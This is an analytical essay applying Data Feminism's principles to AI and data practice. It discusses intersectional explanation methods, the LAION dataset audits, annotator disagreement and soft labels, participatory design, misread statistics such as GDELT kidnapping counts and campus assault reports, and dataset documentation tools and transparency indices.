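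The researchers had told journalists that they shared only links to freely licensed videos and stopped doing so in 2014. Keyes and Austin, who are both trans, obtained about 90 emails through a public records request. The emails and online traces contradicted most of this account. None of the videos that Keyes and Austin could identify had a free licence, the researchers were still giving others access years later, and the full video files were available online without a password in April 2021. The university had approved all 16 data requests it had on record, which came from 15 institutions in seven countries.

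Keyes and Austin write that anger gave them the energy to examine the records more closely. It also affected what they looked for. Their conclusions do not depend on their anger, because readers can check the emails they quote. Without a comparison, nobody can tell whether calmer auditors would have found the same things.

The emotional strain of auditing is a more practical problem. Keyes and Austin found the work mostly unpleasant, but as outsiders they could say so. A company that audits its own systems may ask employees from the affected groups to take part, then expect them to hide their reactions and keep working with the people they are investigating. Such an audit could harm those employees and miss the extent of the damage.

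### Explanations for whom?

*Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (Hancox-Li and Kumar, 2021) applies feminist theories of knowledge to feature-importance methods, which explain a model by giving each input a number for its influence on the result. SHAP, a popular one, uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. It averages how much the result changes when an input is added, over every possible order of adding the inputs.

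Suppose a hiring model rejects 20% of white men, white women and Black men, but 60% of Black women. To explain a Black woman's result by comparison with a white man's, the method first changes race, which has no effect on the rejection rate, and then gender, which adds 40 points. In the other order, gender has no effect and race adds 40 points. Averaging the two orders gives race and gender 20 points each. These averages correctly add up to the 40-point gap, but they make it look as if white women and Black men each face a 20-point penalty, when neither group faces any. They hide the intersectional effect, which is a penalty that only Black women face.

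Developers often defend explanation methods such as SHAP by listing mathematical properties that any good explanation should have. Hancox-Li and Kumar ask who wants these properties and for what purpose. One user study found that SHAP did little to help data scientists spot obvious problems in their data, while another found that its explanations matched human intuition. Hancox-Li and Kumar therefore oppose a universal benchmark and want a wider range of people involved in designing explanations.

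They also acknowledge the advantage of the mathematical approach. When an explanation looks wrong, the model or the explanation method may be at fault, and a guaranteed property helps to rule out the method. An engineer could accept their main point, that different uses need different explanations, without any feminist theory. The theory is more useful for deciding whom to ask. For example, a rejected applicant may want to know what to change, which a developer debugging the model doesn't need to know.

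### The LAION audits

Klein and D'Ignazio argue that the field dismisses knowledge from experience until someone more powerful confirms it. Their example is LAION, a non-profit whose datasets contain captions and links to web images for training AI models. They write that teams led by Black women first documented misogyny, racism, rape and pornography in the data, but LAION took notice only after white researchers at Stanford "replicated" the work.

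The dates support part of this account, but the two studies had different subjects. In October 2021, Abeba Birhane and two colleagues published an audit of LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million captioned images. They found pornography, images of rape, and racist and sexist stereotypes. In a study published in December 2023, Stanford researchers searched LAION-5B, a collection more than ten times as large, for images of child sexual abuse. LAION withdrew its datasets that month. Even the headline of the news story that Klein and D'Ignazio cite attributes the removal to child abuse images.

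Stanford's work was therefore a new finding, not a replication. Because such images are illegal, LAION also had reason to act at once, whoever reported them. Prejudice may have affected how people received the first warning, but this case can't show that, because the warnings differed in content as well as in who gave them. The stronger complaint is that the 2021 audit had given LAION good reason to search its data for abuse, yet more than two years passed before the datasets came down.

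### Present harms and future risks

Klein and D'Ignazio draw a similar contrast between two groups who warn about AI. In their account, people in powerful positions warn of "future hypothetical harm", such as AI robots developing nuclear weapons, while women, queer people and people of colour with equal technical expertise point to the harm AI systems are already doing.

Who gives a warning may explain whether it gets attention, but it can't settle whether the warning is true. Klein and D'Ignazio also want researchers to prevent "predictable harms in advance" of a system's release, so they accept acting on harms that have not happened yet. The disagreement is over which predictions are credible. The principle values lived experience, which nobody has of a harm without precedent, so applying it on its own would always favour present problems.

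Some researchers take both kinds of harm seriously. In 2019 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that dividing the field into near-term and long-term camps was a mistake, because the two sets of concerns are connected. Outside testing, for example, can reveal both a face classifier's errors on darker-skinned women and an AI agent's violations of its instructions. Critics reasonably reply that money and attention are limited, and that a company may prefer to discuss a distant catastrophe rather than the faults of its current product. That is a good reason to watch how companies spend their safety budgets, but it doesn't make the future risks less likely.

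Fewer of these concerns are hypothetical in 2026 than in 2024. Companies now use AI agents that work for hours with little supervision, so whether an AI system will stay within its instructions is now a question about existing products. The people who use these agents can report what goes wrong, and researchers can learn from them as Buolamwini learned from the mask. Researchers still have to depend on tests and argument to study disasters that have never happened.

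## Embracing pluralism in labelling and design

The fifth principle concerns whose knowledge goes into a dataset or a system. In *Unicorns, Janitors, Ninjas, Wizards, and Rock Stars*, the book's fifth chapter, D'Ignazio and Klein argue that many voices give a fuller picture than one expert, and that a project should begin with the people with the least power in the situation it addresses. They do not treat all claims as equally true, but they argue that combining what people know from different positions fills in some of what each person misses.

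That reasoning supports adding perspectives, but giving some of them priority requires a further argument. Part of it comes from Harding, who held that marginalized lives raise questions other people overlook. The other part is moral. People who will live with a system's mistakes deserve a say in it, even on points where they know less than the designers.

### Strangers in the dataset

The chapter's main example is the Anti-Eviction Mapping Project, a San Francisco group that collects eviction data and the stories of displaced tenants. One of its maps plots no-fault evictions, in which the tenant has broken no rule, against the stops of private buses that took technology workers to their offices. Between 2011 and 2013, 69% of these evictions happened within four blocks of a stop. That figure would mean little if 69% of the city's rented homes were also that close to a stop, so it needs a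 comparison. Another map covers San Francisco with five thousand red bubbles, one per eviction, until the streets almost disappear. It can't show what causes evictions, but it also has blue bubbles that play recorded interviews with the people affected.

The Eviction Lab at Princeton University, which Matthew Desmond directs, was building a national database and asked the group for its data. The group wanted to know how the lab would keep the data from landlords. Instead of continuing the conversation, the lab bought records from a property-data broker. Desmond explained that comparing Chicago with Boston requires data in one standard form.

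Desmond has a point, because ranking cities by a count that is thorough in one and patchy in another would give the wrong order. But a standard form makes places comparable only if the records miss about the same share of evictions everywhere. The mapping project and Tenants Together, another housing group, found three times as many evictions in California as the lab did, and the lab warned on its website that its California figures were too low.

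D'Ignazio and Klein say that data don't need cleaning until there are "strangers in the dataset", meaning people who work with records that others collected. At an event in Massachusetts, the data scholar Yanni Loukissas came across a record from Clemson University's library that gave an item's location as "upstate". Librarians in South Carolina know that this means the western end of their state. Replacing the word with a list of counties would help anyone mapping library records across the country, but it would also remove the only sign in the record that someone in South Carolina wrote it. A simple remedy is to keep the original entry in a column beside the cleaned one.

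The chapter also traces the preference for clean, controlled data to eugenics, which many founders of modern statistics supported. D'Ignazio and Klein add that cleaning data does not make anyone a eugenicist. The history is real but of little help to an analyst, who can't tell from a practice's origin whether it loses information in a particular case.

### Five annotators, one label

Majority voting in annotation is also a kind of cleaning. Usually several people label each comment, and the team keeps the most common label and discards the rest. Suppose five annotators read a joke about women drivers, and the two women call it sexist but the three men do not. The majority label is "not sexist", so the dataset treats the joke the same as a comment that nobody called sexist.

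Perspectivist methods preserve annotators' disagreement by changing what the model predicts. Suppose two women label a text "sexist" and three men label it "not sexist". A model trained on soft labels predicts the share of annotators who chose "sexist", so its target is 0.4. A model with one output per annotator makes five predictions from a single encoding of the text, with targets of 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. A model with one output per group has a target of 1 for women and 0 for men.

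The choice affects training through the loss, the number that training minimizes. A common loss is cross-entropy, −[*s* ln *p* + (1 − *s*) ln(1 − *p*)], where *s* is the target and *p* is the model's probability that the joke is sexist. The choice also affects evaluation through the score, which usually measures only whether the model agrees with the majority. The Manhattan distance, 2 × |*s* − *p*|, measures how far the model is from the actual split, from 0 for a perfect match to 2 for the worst possible. The table compares three models' predictions for the joke.

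| Model's probability of "sexist" | Loss with majority target (0) | Loss with soft target (0.4) | Score against majority label | Manhattan distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.98 | Right | 0.6 |
| 40% | 0.51 | 0.67 | Right | 0 |
| 60% | 0.92 | 0.75 | Wrong | 0.4 |

The majority target rewards a model for being confident that the women were wrong, whereas the soft target rewards it for reproducing the split. The 60% model fails the usual test and the 10% model passes, although the 60% model is closer to the five annotators. *What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026) cites a similar reversal in a 2023 competition on detecting sexist tweets, where the top team by majority label placed 14th to 16th when the organizers scored systems against the spread of votes.

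Soft labels still lose information about who disagreed. A model with one output per annotator could assign the two "sexist" votes to two of the men. It would get the majority label right and have a Manhattan distance of zero, yet predict four of the five annotators' votes incorrectly. Researchers therefore also report the error rate across individual annotators, which would be 80% here.

Five votes are also a small sample. If 40% of a large population would call the joke sexist, a random panel of five would have a majority for "sexist" about 32% of the time, so chance alone would often reverse the label. Keeping every vote also preserves mistakes as well as perspectives. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of this research, cites a study in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time.

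### Does keeping the disagreement help?

*Perspectives in Play* (2025) cites earlier findings that soft labels are particularly effective on subjective tasks such as detecting stereotypes and misogyny. The newest results are more mixed.

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 15 teams tried to predict disagreement in four datasets. One dataset contained 18,778 online exchanges that 506 people had labelled ironic or not. Always guessing the most frequent label gave an average error rate of 31.6% on individual votes, and the winning system had an error rate of 28.9%. No other team did significantly better than always guessing the most frequent label.

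The gains were much larger on 500 pairs of questions, where the same four people had rated how similar the questions in each pair were and explained their ratings. The best system cut the average error on these pairs from 36% of the rating scale to 8%. So perspectivist prediction works best when a few people label everything and explain their labels, but this is expensive and means the dataset represents few people.

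The winning system gained a great deal from examples of each annotator's past labels and almost nothing from their demographic details, though some smaller models benefited from knowing nationality and ethnicity. This matters for models meant to represent a group, because an output labelled "women" predicts an average, and individual women may disagree with it. The competition tested systems only on annotators whose earlier labels the systems had seen, so it did not show whether a system can predict a new person's judgment.

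Bazaid and Zubiaga tested the methods on sexism. They collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic and had three native speakers of each dialect label its comments. They trained two Arabic language models using majority labels, soft labels or a separate output for each annotator. Scores against the majority label were almost identical, between 0.751 and 0.755 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The average Manhattan distance fell from 0.508 with majority labels to 0.486 with soft labels and 0.470 with separate outputs, but most of the individual comparisons were inconclusive.

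Soft labels mainly redistributed the errors. The models usually matched the annotators more closely on contested comments but less closely on comments where all three had agreed. None of the methods could reliably identify which comments people would disagree about, so a moderation team can't yet rely on such a model to send disputed cases to a human.

Even a perfect prediction of the split would not settle whose judgement should count. Soft labels give every annotator equal weight, whereas the fifth principle gives priority to the people most affected. Jury learning makes the choice explicit by predicting individual votes and having the system's operator specify who sits on the jury. If the women and men in the example are typical, a jury of three women and two men would call the joke sexist and a jury of two women and three men would not, so somebody still has to justify the jury's composition.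 Xu and Jurgens found that most work on fairness in this area is "descriptive rather than normative", meaning that it reports how predictions differ between groups but not how they should.

### Data for good and data for co-liberation

Annotators usually arrive after someone else has decided what to build. D'Ignazio and Klein want to change who makes that decision. They contrast "data for good", a popular name for socially engaged data projects, with data for co-liberation, and their table lists seven features that belong only to co-liberation:

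- Members of minoritized groups lead the project.
- They also manage its money and resources.
- The community owns and governs the data.
- Community members check the quantitative analysis against what they know.
- Data scientists act as facilitators and guides.
- The project teaches data skills.
- It builds solidarity within the community.

The contrast is overstated, because the same chapter cites the researcher Sara Hooker's classification of data for good, which includes data-education programmes in underserved communities as one of its four types. The table is more useful as a checklist, especially its items on money and ownership, which two parties can write into a contract and verify later.

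*Come to us first* (Lin, Karusala and colleagues, 2024), which D'Ignazio co-wrote, uses data feminism to examine "AI for social good" partnerships. It draws on interviews with 16 people from non-profits, international organizations and government agencies about 14 projects in fields such as farming, public health and refugee aid. Only two of the projects had reached real-world use.

Interviewees mostly described funders as the strongest influence. In one project, the organization proposed several ideas, and the technology company funding the project chose a lower-priority one. The grant paid for three months of help from a student team, which published a paper about its model, but the organization never used the model. The organizations' staff also did much of the work. They collected data, obtained official approvals and persuaded suspicious residents to take part. When a student team reported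 accuracy above 90%, one project manager suspected from experience that the model had merely memorized its training examples.

The interviewees wanted developers to consult them before choosing a problem, share leadership and train their staff. Lin and colleagues note that both successful projects had these features and recommend co-liberation as a guiding principle. The evidence for this recommendation is thin. They report that the organizations initiated seven of the 14 projects, including both successes, but if it made no difference who initiated a project, both successes would still be among those seven about 23% of the time. One of the two organizations behind the successful projects had hired a software company, so its control came from being the customer. It got a basic statistical model instead of an elaborate AI tool, which suggests that freedom to choose a simple method matters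 too.

Half the interviewees worked for international organizations. Lin and colleagues did not interview the farmers, patients or refugees the projects were meant to help, and an organization's leadership is not the same as a community's. The interviews are much better evidence for the complaints about funding, which came from people in very different places.

### Asking people about a maternal health chatbot

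Antoniak, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *NLP for Maternal Healthcare*, consulted people earlier, before there was a product. They let three groups in the United States try a chatbot based on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now long out of date. The first group was 39 participants in an online workshop, mostly from community organizations, research and public health. The other two, recruited through a survey website, were 30 healthcare workers and 30 people who had given birth in the previous five years. Each participant picked the five values they considered most important for such tools.

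Healthcare workers and birthing people picked safety, privacy and performance more often than workshop participants, who more often picked inclusiveness. Healthcare workers cared more than the other groups about transparency and accountability, and less about human autonomy. The groups were small, so the exact differences are unreliable. The 30 birthing people included about five Black participants, although Black women in the United States are much more likely than white women to die in childbirth.

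Antoniak and colleagues used the discussions, the survey and earlier literature to develop nine principles, including attention to power within the care team and respect for the birthing person's own decisions. They also told researchers to be ready to abandon the technology if it brings no clear benefit. The literature they used included *Data Feminism*, so the overlap with data feminism is not independent confirmation. Participants' written comments are more informative. One mother wished she had had the chatbot during night feedings, partly for company. A healthcare worker wrote that it could replace doulas, who give non-medical support during childbirth.

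### Participation is not a design fix

Antoniak and colleagues warn against using participants as an "ethical veneer" on exploitative tools. Mona Sloane and colleagues make a broader argument in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, which distinguishes participation as work, as consultation and as justice. People whose clicks and labels train a system already participate as workers, often without pay or consent. In consultation, developers ask for opinions in a short exercise that they control. Participation as justice requires a long-term relationship in which participants can change the outcome. A company that offers consultation but advertises it as justice improves its reputation without giving up any control.

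Cunningham, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing NLP Data Equity*, surveyed American practitioners who work with language data and found persistent tension between commercial aims and commitments to equity. They discuss "diversity-washing" and call for rules that protect community consent and give practitioners more power to act.

Very large language models make participation harder still. Their training text comes from so many writers that no team could consult them all. Developers don't know in advance what people will use the model for, so they can't identify everyone it will affect. Few participants could build an alternative if the developer ignored them.

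One response is to ask the public for rules. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained a model on the result. This gave the public influence over a model's behaviour. But the organizers kept statements that won broad agreement and so dropped contested views, much as majority voting does. The participants also did not decide whether to build the model.

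Another response is to involve people closer to where a model is used. *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (2024), co-written by Harini Suresh, who had worked on the feminicide classifier, proposes a layer between the general model and its applications. In this layer, people in one field, such as clinical care or journalism, would develop shared tools and rules. This is more realistic, because nurses and patients can judge a medical chatbot far better than they can judge a trillion words of training text. However, the general model's owner would still control it.

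D'Ignazio and Klein argue that scale is possible, citing the Global Atlas of Environmental Justice, which had gathered almost three thousand cases of ecological conflict by working with local activists. The atlas shows that a project can grow by combining local efforts. It also sorts the cases into a common typology, so it needed some of the standardization that D'Ignazio and Klein distrust.

### When affected people disagree

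Giving priority to the people most affected doesn't settle disagreements among them. The mother awake at night and the doula who may lose work both have a great deal at stake in the chatbot, and they could disagree about it.

A sensible start is to consult each group separately. *Towards culturally-appropriate conversational AI for health in the majority world* (2025), a study of health chatbots in Latin America, held separate workshops for laypeople and professionals. Patients may hesitate to discuss their health in front of experts, and professionals may not speak honestly about patients in front of them. *Where is this coming from?* (2026), on AI information around childbirth, covered the same four topics with birthing people, clinicians and health workers so that their answers could be compared, adjusting the wording to each role.

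Many disagreements do not need a single answer. For example, a chatbot can let each user decide whether a midwife sees the conversation. With a content filter, however, a post either stays up or comes down for everyone. When one decision must apply to everyone, the designers should settle in advance whose judgment counts on which point. Patients can best judge whether an explanation frightens them, for example, and clinicians whether a dose is safe.

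The hardest cases involve a benefit to many people and a serious harm to a few. Giving a veto to the group that would suffer the worst harm keeps others from outvoting it, but also lets a small group withhold something useful from everyone else. The fifth principle gives a reason to hear that group first but doesn't specify how to weigh its loss, so whoever decides should publish the reasons and the dissent.

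### Does the framework travel?

Klein and D'Ignazio acknowledge that their account of power has American roots and is not the only one, and that other theorists start from capitalism or colonialism. They also draw on Latin America's "green wave" of abortion activism, which won legalization in Argentina. They attribute its success partly to the way it linked gender to labor and economic demands.

The questions about power seem to apply across countries. Lin and colleagues all work in the United States and searched only English-language sources, yet an interviewee in India and another in Kenya both described funding that ran out after a year, before anyone had a working tool. Asking who pays and who sets the goal was useful in both countries.

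American forms usually ask about race, but other social divisions may matter more elsewhere. *Beyond Judgment* (2026) surveyed 107 mothers, some of whom said they liked asking a language model for support because it would not judge them. This was more common among mothers in joint families, who live with relatives beyond their partner and children. Bazaid and Zubiaga cite an Arabic dataset in which annotators' judgments of misogyny differed systematically with their gender and degree of religious belief. Researchers have to learn which divisions matter from the people they affect.

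Judgments about sexism are harder still to transfer. Bazaid and Zubiaga gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra the same definition of sexism that they gave their annotators. They then examined 89 comments that it marked as sexist but that the majority of annotators and both locally trained models marked as not sexist. Thirty-five were religious or modesty advice, such as a comment telling a woman that the hijab is an obligation. All three annotators had labelled 23 of the 35 as not sexist. Bazaid and Zubiaga could not tell whether the model was biased against religious content or interpreted gender norms differently from the annotators.

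Two of the three annotators for each dialect were men, so a feminist researcher has good reason to distrust a majority label. The 23 unanimous cases are harder, because the woman on the panel agreed. One young woman can't speak for a country, and a larger panel of women might disagree among themselves. But if most of them also saw nothing sexist in the advice, the fifth principle would require an outside researcher to defer to local knowledge, while the second would require the same researcher to challenge a norm that restricts women. D'Ignazio and Klein warn that pluralism is not relativism, which leaves the researcher free to disagree with the panel but not to record that disagreement as the panel's label.

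## Considering context and documenting datasets

If a dataset held only the majority labels for the Arabic comments, its users could not tell from it that two of the three annotators for each dialect were men. Under the sixth principle, researchers find out such facts before analysing data and keep them attached to the data afterwards. D'Ignazio and Klein argue in the book's sixth chapter, *The Numbers Don't Speak for Themselves*, that data are products of unequal social relations. An analyst who doesn't know who collected the data, how, and under what pressures can easily misread them.

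The chapter title is a reply to Chris Anderson, an editor of *Wired* magazine, who wrote in 2008 that "the numbers speak for themselves". Statisticians usually study a sample and need theory to judge whether it represents the whole population. Anderson thought data on everybody would make that theory unnecessary. D’Ignazio and Klein argue that large datasets are often less complete than they look. One collection, said to hold every public comment on Reddit, lacked at least 36 million of them, and at least 15 peer-reviewed studies had used it. Even a complete dataset may record something other than what the analyst wants to know, and then collecting more of the same data does not help.

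### News reports counted as kidnappings

In April 2014 the militant group Boko Haram kidnapped 276 schoolgirls from Chibok, in northern Nigeria. The data journalism site FiveThirtyEight then published charts in which kidnappings in Nigeria rose steeply. According to OpenNews' *GDELT and the Problem of Decontextualized Data*, FiveThirtyEight's articles reported 2,285 kidnappings in the first four months of 2014, including 151 on the day of the Chibok attack.

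The figures came from GDELT, a database that software builds by scanning news reports for events, people and places. Erin Simpson, a political scientist, pointed out that its counts reflect the number of stories journalists publish. If ten kidnappings took place in each of two years, and each one led to two stories in the first year and 20 in the second, the database would show 20 events and then 200, although only the coverage had changed.

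FiveThirtyEight first tried to fix the problem by dividing the number of kidnappings by the number of all events in the database. This corrects for general growth in news coverage, but not for a surge in coverage of one story. One apparent centre of kidnapping on its map, in Kaduna state, was the point the software assigned to reports that gave no exact location in Nigeria. The site eventually withdrew its claims and apologised.

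D'Ignazio and Klein put much of the blame on GDELT. Its documentation stated that the database excluded events it had already recorded, but a 2013 research paper explained that it removed repeats only within each publication, so one kidnapping reported by 50 newspapers could appear 50 times. A careful journalist could have read the documentation and still made the mistake. D'Ignazio and Klein suggest using the database to study which events the world's press chooses to cover, and it might be a good source for that.

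### Reported assaults on US campuses

The book's second case concerns a law named after Jeanne Clery, a student who was raped and murdered in her room at Lehigh University in 1986. Since 1990 the Clery Act has required American colleges to publish yearly counts of crimes on campus. In 2016 three students in D'Ignazio's journalism class noticed that Williams College, a small rural college, seemed to have an epidemic of sexual assault, while Boston University reported very few cases for its size. They compared the counts with anonymous surveys and interviewed experts and survivors. They concluded that the truth was closer to the reverse, because many colleges with high counts gave survivors more support and so received more reports.

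The table shows how this can happen at two invented colleges.

| | College A | College B |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Assaults in a year | 400 | 200 |
| Share that survivors report | 5% | 20% |
| Official count | 20 | 40 |

College B has half as many assaults as College A but twice the official count, because survivors at B are four times as likely to report. A machine learning model trained and tested on the official counts would rate B as more dangerous and still score well, as COMPAS could with arrest records.

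An analyst who knows the reporting rates can recover the true figures by division (20 ÷ 0.05 = 400 and 40 ÷ 0.20 = 200). Estimating those rates takes a separate source, usually an anonymous survey. *The Value and Validity of Self-Reported Survey Data on the Rape Experiences* (2022) compares survey results with official counts at nine colleges. More than 23,000 undergraduates responded, and their answers implied about 2,380 rapes in the 2014–15 academic year. Of these, about 770 happened on campus, about 170 were reported to the college or campus police, and about 60 met both conditions, as the law requires for the official count. The colleges had published a total of 40 for 2014, which is within the survey's margin of error (30 to 90).

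These results weaken the book's suggestion that colleges deliberately undercount. At these nine, the official figures missed most rapes because victims had not told the college or because the rape had happened elsewhere. But the survey team had invited 24 colleges (Krebs, Lindquist and colleagues, 2016, *Campus Climate Survey Validation Study*), and those with something to hide had good reason to refuse. The margin of error is also wide enough for the nine to have left out half their cases. In 2015, the legal scholar Corey Rayburn Yung found stronger evidence of undercounting. Colleges reported about 44% more sexual assaults while federal auditors were checking their records, and the figures fell back afterwards.

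White Berheide (2025), in *A Comparison of Four Different Measures of Sexual Assault*, is more favourable to the official data. The study found that nine of the ten college characteristics that predicted the official assault rate also predicted two estimates of how many assaults go unreported, and concluded that official data and surveys "largely tell the same story". This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because each estimate compares a college's official count with an assault rate assumed to be the same at every college, such as one woman in five, and so is largely the official rate on a different scale. Assuming a single rate also ignores the differences between colleges that the Emerson students found.

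Context also matters when researchers present their results. D'Ignazio and Klein redraw a chart from a study of more than 45,000 people in New York City jails, in which white people were more likely to receive a mental health diagnosis. They change its title from "Mental Health in Jail" to "Racism in Jail", with a subtitle about white people getting more mental health services. The study attributed part of the gap to discrimination in the jails and part to differences in diagnosis before people arrived. The new title leaves out that distinction, and the subtitle refers to services although the chart shows diagnoses. A neutral title with a sentence on the study's explanation would give readers more context.

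### Data cascades

In *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"*, Sambasivan and colleagues (2021) studied how such errors spread through AI projects. They interviewed 53 practitioners in India, the United States, and East and West Africa who worked on high-stakes uses of AI, such as health care and lending. They used "data cascade" to mean a chain of events in which an early data problem causes growing trouble later. Of the practitioners, 92% had experienced at least one cascade in a project, and 45% had experienced two or more.

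The invented colleges can illustrate a cascade, in which each later step relies on an original misreading. Suppose officials take College B's count of 40 as a sign of danger and cut its budget. The college closes its support service, and the share of assaults that survivors report falls from 20% to 5%. The next count is 10, which appears to confirm the misreading, so the officials conclude that the cut worked and cut budgets elsewhere.

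The interviewees rarely noticed a cascade early, because the usual tests measure a model against the data it was built from. Many also felt that their employers and their field rewarded work on models more than work on data. About a fifth of the accounts mentioned poor documentation between organizations, fewer than mentioned messy conditions in the physical world or a lack of expertise in the subject, so better documentation would prevent only some cascades. The percentages come from the interviewees' recollections of their own projects, so they show that the problem is common among such teams but not how common it is across the industry.

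Desmond Patton, who directs the research group SAFElab at Columbia University, wanted to use Twitter posts to understand and prevent gang violence in Chicago. Although he is Black and grew up in the city, he could not understand what young people were writing. The lab therefore hired young people who had been in gangs to label posts and train social work students to do the same. The labelers recognized that some posts containing the word "kill" were quoting the rapper Lil Durk and were not threats. The lab then trained a classifier on the labeled posts. D'Ignazio and Klein do not report how accurate the classifier was.

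### Four documents that record context

The simplest tool is the data biography, which the data scientist Heather Krause designed for people about to analyse someone else's data, particularly journalists. The analyst writes a short history of the dataset, covering where it came from, who collected it, when, how and why, and in some versions who owns it. Gaps in the biography are a useful warning because they show what the analyst could not find out.

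In 2018 the linguist Emily Bender and the information scientist Batya Friedman proposed the data statement, a description of a language dataset written by its creators. The first version had nine parts, including the reason for choosing the texts, the language variety, and the demographics of the speakers and annotators. A statement for the Arabic sexism dataset would list its three dialects and the number of men and women among its annotators.

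McMillan-Major, Bender and Friedman (2024) describe how they revised data statements, a tool for documenting datasets. In May 2020, 38 practitioners from 16 countries spent three online sessions drafting statements for 29 datasets and interviewing one another about them. The team then checked its new version against datasheets for datasets, a similar tool. The second version has 15 parts, with new ones for limitations, preprocessing and ethical review. Participants had used a section about recording equipment to describe other technical faults, such as dead links and errors in scanned text, so the team widened it to cover them. Researchers working with an archive in Edinburgh later wrote data statements for their own project.

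Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets in 2018, modelled on the sheets that come with electronic components. A dataset's creators fill in a datasheet by answering questions about why they made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and processed the data, what it is suitable for, and who will distribute and maintain it. Gebru's team refined the questions after feedback from legal scholars and studies with users. The 2021 version groups the questions on suitable uses separately and spreads the legal and ethical questions across the stages of a dataset's life.

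Model cards, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, describe the trained model. A card covers the model's intended uses, the data used to train and test it, ethical concerns, and its performance for different groups. Mitchell's team, which included Gebru and Deborah Raji, asked developers to report results for combinations of characteristics as well as for each characteristic alone. A card for Microsoft's 2017 face product would have listed its 20.8% error rate on darker-skinned women beside its 6.3% overall rate. The original cards were meant to be one or two pages long. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets, has since published a template with a section on environmental impact. Large AI companies now publish "system cards", which can exceed a hundred pages and concentrate on safety tests.

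A good warning can be much shorter than any of these. The guide to WomanStats, a database on the status of women around the world, warns users that its scale of reported rape is "a completely unreliable indicator" of how much rape actually occurs in many countries. It directs them to a combined scale that also accounts for laws, enforcement and taboos.

### How many datasets and models have them

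Evidence on the use of dataset documentation is mixed. McMillan-Major and colleagues report that NeurIPS recommended datasheets, data statements or a similar label for its new datasets in 2021 and 2022, and that the datasheets paper had more than 1,000 citations. But researchers can cite the paper without filling in a datasheet.

Surveys of Hugging Face measure documentation more directly. In 2024 Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards on the site. Fewer than half of its models had a card, but those that did accounted for most downloads. Developers usually described the training and most often skipped the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact. Yang, Liang and Zou (2024) studied 7,433 dataset cards in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had cards with every recommended section, compared with 7.9% of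 datasets with no downloads. Good documentation may attract users, or popular datasets may have better-funded creators. Even in the popular datasets' cards, only about 2% of the text dealt with considerations for using the data, which is where a warning about reporting rates would belong.

The companies behind the most widely used models disclose little about their data. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether they name their main data sources and say how they pay data workers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) reports that the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Training data was among the topics companies disclosed least about, and no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped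 with its test data.

Most of the 17-point drop in the average comes from the change in which companies were scored. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team made several indicators stricter and scored four companies for the first time, all of which did badly. Without those four, the 2025 average is about 49, compared with about 55 for the same nine companies in 2024. Some of the decline is real, because only 30% of the companies that the team contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74%.

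Laws have begun to require some disclosure of training data. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce this requirement only since August 2, 2026 (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026). It can now fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). California has required developers of generative AI to describe their training data publicly since January 2026.

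A legal requirement binds companies that would ignore a recommendation, but the European summary is weaker than a data statement. It mainly lists sources, including the websites that supplied the most text, partly to help copyright holders enforce their rights. An author could use it to find out whether a company had copied a site, but it would not show which groups of people wrote the text or were left out. Because the Commission has had its powers only since August, there is little evidence yet on whether the summaries are accurate.

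### What documentation costs and what it misses

Good documentation takes time. The guide to data statements contains 63 recommendations, and some of the information, such as speakers' ages or ethnic backgrounds, is hard to get unless the team plans for it before collecting data. Those details can also identify people in a small community, so the paradox of exposure applies to documentation as well as datasets.

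Software could reduce the work of documenting datasets, but McMillan-Major and colleagues want people to write most of each data statement themselves because the writing makes them think about their data. That is a good reason when a dataset is new, but for an old one whose creators have moved on, an automatic count of languages or missing values is better than nothing.

Even complete documentation can be wrong. GDELT's documentation encouraged the error about kidnappings, and the person who published the Reddit collection mistakenly believed that it was complete. Publishers have reasons to exaggerate and often lack the means to check, so a datasheet is better evidence when an outsider has tested some of its claims. D'Ignazio and Klein doubt that users on a deadline can do this work, and governments are short of staff. The US Department of Education, for example, had 16 people to monitor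 crime reporting at more than 7,000 institutions. D'Ignazio and Klein see promise in librarians, journalists and non-profits, provided that funders spend as much on context as on publishing data.

Developers cannot fully document the training data of the largest language models in the way that Bender and Friedman proposed. Someone who read 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 33,000 years to read a trillion words, and nobody knows who wrote most of them. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) used the term "documentation debt" for data that developers leave undocumented until there is too much to document. It advised them to budget for documentation from the start and to collect only as much data as they could document. *Documentation & accountability*, a statement from DAIR, the research institute that Gebru later founded, similarly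 favours collecting only the data that a particular model needs.

Curating a small dataset works well for narrow tasks. The feminicide classifiers started with about 400 articles each, which a team can read, discuss and describe. The approach works poorly for general chatbots, which get much of their ability from the size and variety of their training text. A developer who followed the advice in full would have to give up building them, which some supporters of smaller datasets would welcome. Curating a small dataset also gives a few people the power to decide what belongs in it, so the same questions apply about who they are and whom they left out.

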